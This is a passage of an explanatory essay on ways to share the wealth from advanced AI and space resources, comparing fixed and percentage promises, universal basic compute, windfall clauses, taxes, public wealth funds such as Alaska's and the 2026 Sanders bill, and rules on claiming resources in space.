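| What happens as the total grows? | It stays the same | It grows at the same rate | It grows only as far as the owner reinvests the returns |
| What happens as land and energy get dearer? | It provides the same watts or hectares | It buys less land and energy if people receive it as money | Land gains value, but other assets may not keep up |
| Who has to measure the total? | Nobody | An authority that everyone accepts | Nobody |
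| Who can take it away? | Whoever controls the land or power supply | Whoever has to pay | Governments and courts, or buyers if the owner sells |

Promising people only a percentage would be dangerous at first. One per cent of the 20 terawatts the world uses now is 0.2 terawatts, a quarter of what human bodies burn. A fixed 20 terawatts would exceed 1% of the total until the total reached 2,000 terawatts, which would take 31 years at 15% growth and 154 years at 3%. People could protect themselves both before and after that point by demanding 20 terawatts or 1%, whichever was larger.

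People promised a percentage would also need a total that everyone accepted. AI's compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but its electricity use grew by only 50%, according to the IEA. Anyone who owed a percentage would have a reason to prefer the smaller figure.

A shareholder with 1% of a company doesn't need an agreed total, but people can lose assets by selling them. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply because they needed the money or didn't know what the shares were worth, and much of the country's industry ended up with a few buyers. Giving people energy or compute directly carries the same risk if they can permanently sell their right to it.

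### One per cent of the Sun's output

The Sun emits 380 trillion terawatts. One per cent of that, shared equally among eight billion people, would give each person 475 terawatts, about 24 times what the whole world uses today.

People could use almost none of that on Earth. Keeping waste-heat warming below 6 °C would limit each person to about 1.3 megawatts, one part in 365 million of what they would own.

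They could use the rest to run computers in orbit, or rent their sunlight to a company. But the rent would be paid in money, so what it could buy on Earth would again depend on prices.

People with a right to sunlight would still need solar collectors. They would have to pay somebody to build them or let the builder keep part of the power. Even if the builder kept nine-tenths, each person would get more than twice the power the whole world uses now.

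The Sun's output has an advantage as the basis for a promise because it hardly changes and any astronomer can measure it. One per cent of it is therefore a nearly fixed amount as well as a fixed percentage, and nobody could reduce what people receive by under-reporting the total.

### A slice of compute for everyone

OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested "universal basic compute" in May 2024 (Business Insider, *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*, 2024). Everybody would get a share of the compute behind GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. He never went into further detail, according to TechSpot. In a February 2025 essay, he raised the idea of a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth (Kowatek, 2025).

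The world's AI chips can perform about 1.5 × 10^22 operations a second. Divided equally among eight billion people, that would be enough for each person to get a chatbot answer every 53 seconds. If people received only 1% of the total, each could get an answer every hour and a half.

A "slice" could mean a fixed number of operations or a percentage. If AI compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a fixed quota set at an equal share of today's compute would be 0.26% of an equal share after five years. The quota would still answer at least as many prompts as it does today, but compute would have become cheap, which would hurt anyone hoping to live by reselling it. A slice of one model's compute would be an even weaker promise, because it would end when OpenAI retired the model. OpenAI also rents most of its compute, so it would be promising people capacity that belongs to cloud companies.

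Altman has since moved towards ownership. The commentator Nicolle Weeks reports that in 2026 he said a fixed cash payment wouldn't meet people's needs and proposed collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else".

Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns broadly. A government can take the rent from land without reducing the supply, because nobody had to build the land. But companies build data centres because they expect to keep what they earn. AI chips might also lose 30% of their value a year, so a public fund that owned chips and handed out all its earnings would soon own very little. Sunlight is more like land, because nobody has to produce it.

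### Windfall clauses and taxes

If people are promised a percentage, somebody has to pay it. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit in advance to giving away a significant part of their profits if those profits ever became extremely large, for example more than 1% of the world's economic output. Making this commitment costs a company little while such profits are unlikely, and it may win the company goodwill.

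This clause would apply only to annual profits above 1% of world output. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the threshold would be about $1.2 trillion, far more than any company has ever made. If a company's profits reached 5% of world output and it owed a fifth of everything above the threshold, it would pay 0.8% of world output, or about $120 per person worldwide. If the world economy were 100 times larger, the same percentage would come to $12,000 per person.

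The company might avoid paying by spending all its revenue on research, which would leave no profit, or by splitting into several companies that each stayed below the threshold. The clause would have to prevent both in an economy its drafters had never seen.

OpenAI once made a similar promise and later changed it. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the non-profit that controlled the company. In October 2025 it removed the cap and gave the non-profit about 26% of the company instead. The non-profit gained an asset that was valuable immediately, but gave up its claim to returns above the cap, which would have been worth most if AI had made OpenAI extremely rich.

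A government can force a company to pay only if the company or its assets are within its jurisdiction. Trammell and Patel expect capital to move more easily once factories no longer need skilled workers nearby. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One raises its tax, so the investor reinvests all returns in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much capital as the high-tax country after about eight years. If capital earns 100% a year, that will take seven months. New technology might also let capital work in space or international waters, outside any country's jurisdiction.

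Large countries have pressured tax havens before. A 2010 US law imposed a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks that didn't report their American account holders, and Switzerland abandoned its banking secrecy. But a tax haven that attracted most of the world's robots could soon outgrow the countries pressuring it.

Trammell and Patel particularly favour taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing it should reduce saving by less than taxing the living would. A flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, wouldn't discourage saving in their model, but it wouldn't stop capital from becoming concentrated. It would also collect nothing from a fund that reinvested all its income forever. A government could slow this concentration by requiring the rich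 to spend a minimum amount each year. It might also have to limit how fast other people spend the assets they live on.

Owners can't move land abroad to avoid tax. But a tax on land and minerals can't raise more than those resources earn, which is about 5% of world income. Trammell and Patel expect that share to rise towards 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. The tax would therefore raise too little to replace wages at first, but it could support everyone later, once land and energy were the main things in short supply.

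### Public wealth funds

Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a public fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The payment was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill that lists Alaska's fund among its precedents. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half because of a budget shortfall, and the next year Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that residents are entitled only to what the legislature votes to pay.

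Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. The government aims to withdraw about 3% of the fund a year on average, and spends the money on public services instead of sending people cheques. The fund invests only abroad, so it can keep its stake in a company wherever the company moves, an advantage a national tax doesn't have. But Norway bought those shares with oil income, and most countries have no comparable income to invest.

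How much a fund pays out determines whether it keeps its share of the total. If its investments return r a year, it pays out p and the total grows at g, then

growth rate of the fund's share = r − p − g

If the fund earned 20% a year and paid out 5% while the total grew by 18%, its share would shrink by 3% a year and halve every 23 years. The payments would still grow by 15% a year. To keep its share, the fund could pay out only 2%.

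The bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 would require any company with more than $200 million in annual AI revenue to issue new shares to a public fund, for free, until the fund held 50% of its stock. Whenever the company issued shares to anyone else, it would have to give the fund an equal number, so new investors couldn't dilute the public's half.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) estimates that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The plan relies on the AI companies to pay that dividend (Fortune, 2026). Private shareholders would receive the same dividend on their half, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total, about as much as the IEA expects five large technology companies to spend on capital projects in 2026. If the companies paid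 less, the fund might not have enough cash to pay people the full amount, because the bill prohibits payments that would require it to sell its shares.

Sanders' office adds that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. But the public would own half of their shares, so payments to the public would fall too.

The president would choose seven commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the commissioners would vote with the public's shares. Congress would decide how to distribute the money, so Americans would have no firmer claim to a payment than Alaskans do. Scott Stanford objects in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches* that such plans leave the shares with the government and don't explain how a citizen would hold a stake.

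Critics told The Center Square that the bill would drive AI companies abroad. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged it unlikely to become law under Republicans. The law firm WilmerHale reported in November 2026 that Democrats had since won both houses of Congress. But the bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January, and a new version would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

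OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) also supports sharing the gains from AI, but the stake the company has discussed with the government is much smaller. The Decoder reports that, under the proposal, every leading US AI developer would put 5% of its shares into a joint fund modelled on Alaska's. OpenAI's part would be worth over $40 billion, or about $125 per American, and a 5% annual payout would be about $6 each. Tom's Hardware reports that none of the other companies had indicated they would take part. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the stake would give the government a financial interest when it decides whether to restrict an OpenAI model.

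Both plans would pay only Americans. If everyone in the world shared the $350 billion a year that Sanders hopes to distribute, each person would get $44.

### Who gets the resources in space?

If most growth happens away from Earth, rules about sunlight and asteroids could matter more than any national fund. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory anywhere in space, including the Moon and the planets. It leaves open whether a company can own what it mines there. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to keep resources they extract in space, and several other countries have passed similar laws.

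The treaty also sets no limit on how much sunlight a country or company may collect. It bars countries from claiming space "by means of use or occupation", so lawyers could argue that surrounding the Sun with collectors would break it. No court has ruled on the question.

Countries have already agreed to reserve positions in geostationary orbit, a scarce resource. A satellite there stays above the same point on the equator, and the orbit has room for a limited number. Poorer countries feared that by the time they could launch satellites, richer ones would have taken all the best positions. In the 1980s, members of the International Telecommunication Union therefore set aside at least one position, with radio frequencies, for every member country. A reserved position is useful only to a country that can pay for a satellite or find a partner who will.

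MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that whoever first exploits the solar system's resources could turn a temporary technological lead into lasting dominance without attacking other countries or making them poorer. Other countries would keep the same amount of resources, but their share of the total would collapse. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, so the first to settle them might keep them indefinitely.

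One proposal is to ban private claims to space resources or require United Nations approval for them. These rules could take effect only once they were needed, for example when the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Missions beyond the solar system could require broad international consent.

MacAskill and Moorhouse want countries to negotiate while nobody knows who will be ahead. Once one country had clearly won, it would have little reason to share. Before then, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of everything to a 20% chance of getting it all. The two are equally good on the linear measure of value, but on the logarithmic measure, a fifth of the Sun's output is worth 14.0 units, while a one-in-five chance of all of it is worth 2.9 on average.

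### The case against early promises

Paying people early could slow growth. Suppose an economy grows by 20% a year because owners reinvest everything, and a government takes a tenth of their income for people to spend. Growth falls to 18%, and after 50 years the economy is only 37% as large as it would have been. If people waited 50 years before claiming their tenth, they would then get 2.7 times as much a year as if they had claimed it from the start. But they would have received nothing until then, and they might no longer be able to make anyone pay.

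An early promise might also be far too small. A government in 1900 might have thought it generous to guarantee everyone one horsepower. That is 746 watts, less than a third of what the average person uses now.

It is also too early to know who else will have a claim. If humans divided all of space among themselves today, digital minds created later would have to live on whatever humans chose to give them. Reserving 1% for humans and leaving the rest undecided would avoid much of that problem.

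Binding agreements would make mistakes harder to correct. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI could enforce treaties indefinitely, even if every signatory came to regret them. Ordinary treaties can be too weak, because powerful countries can refuse to accept them. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea called the minerals of the deep seabed "the common heritage of mankind" and required mining companies to share technology with poorer countries. The United States and other rich countries objected, and in 1994 negotiators dropped that requirement before any commercial mining had begun.

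Countries could agree to wait instead of dividing everything now. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary ban on sending probes to settle other star systems, which would give people time to work out a fair division with the help of more capable AI. Countries could lift the ban if it turned out to be a mistake, but they would have little hope of catching a probe that had already left at 99% of the speed of light.
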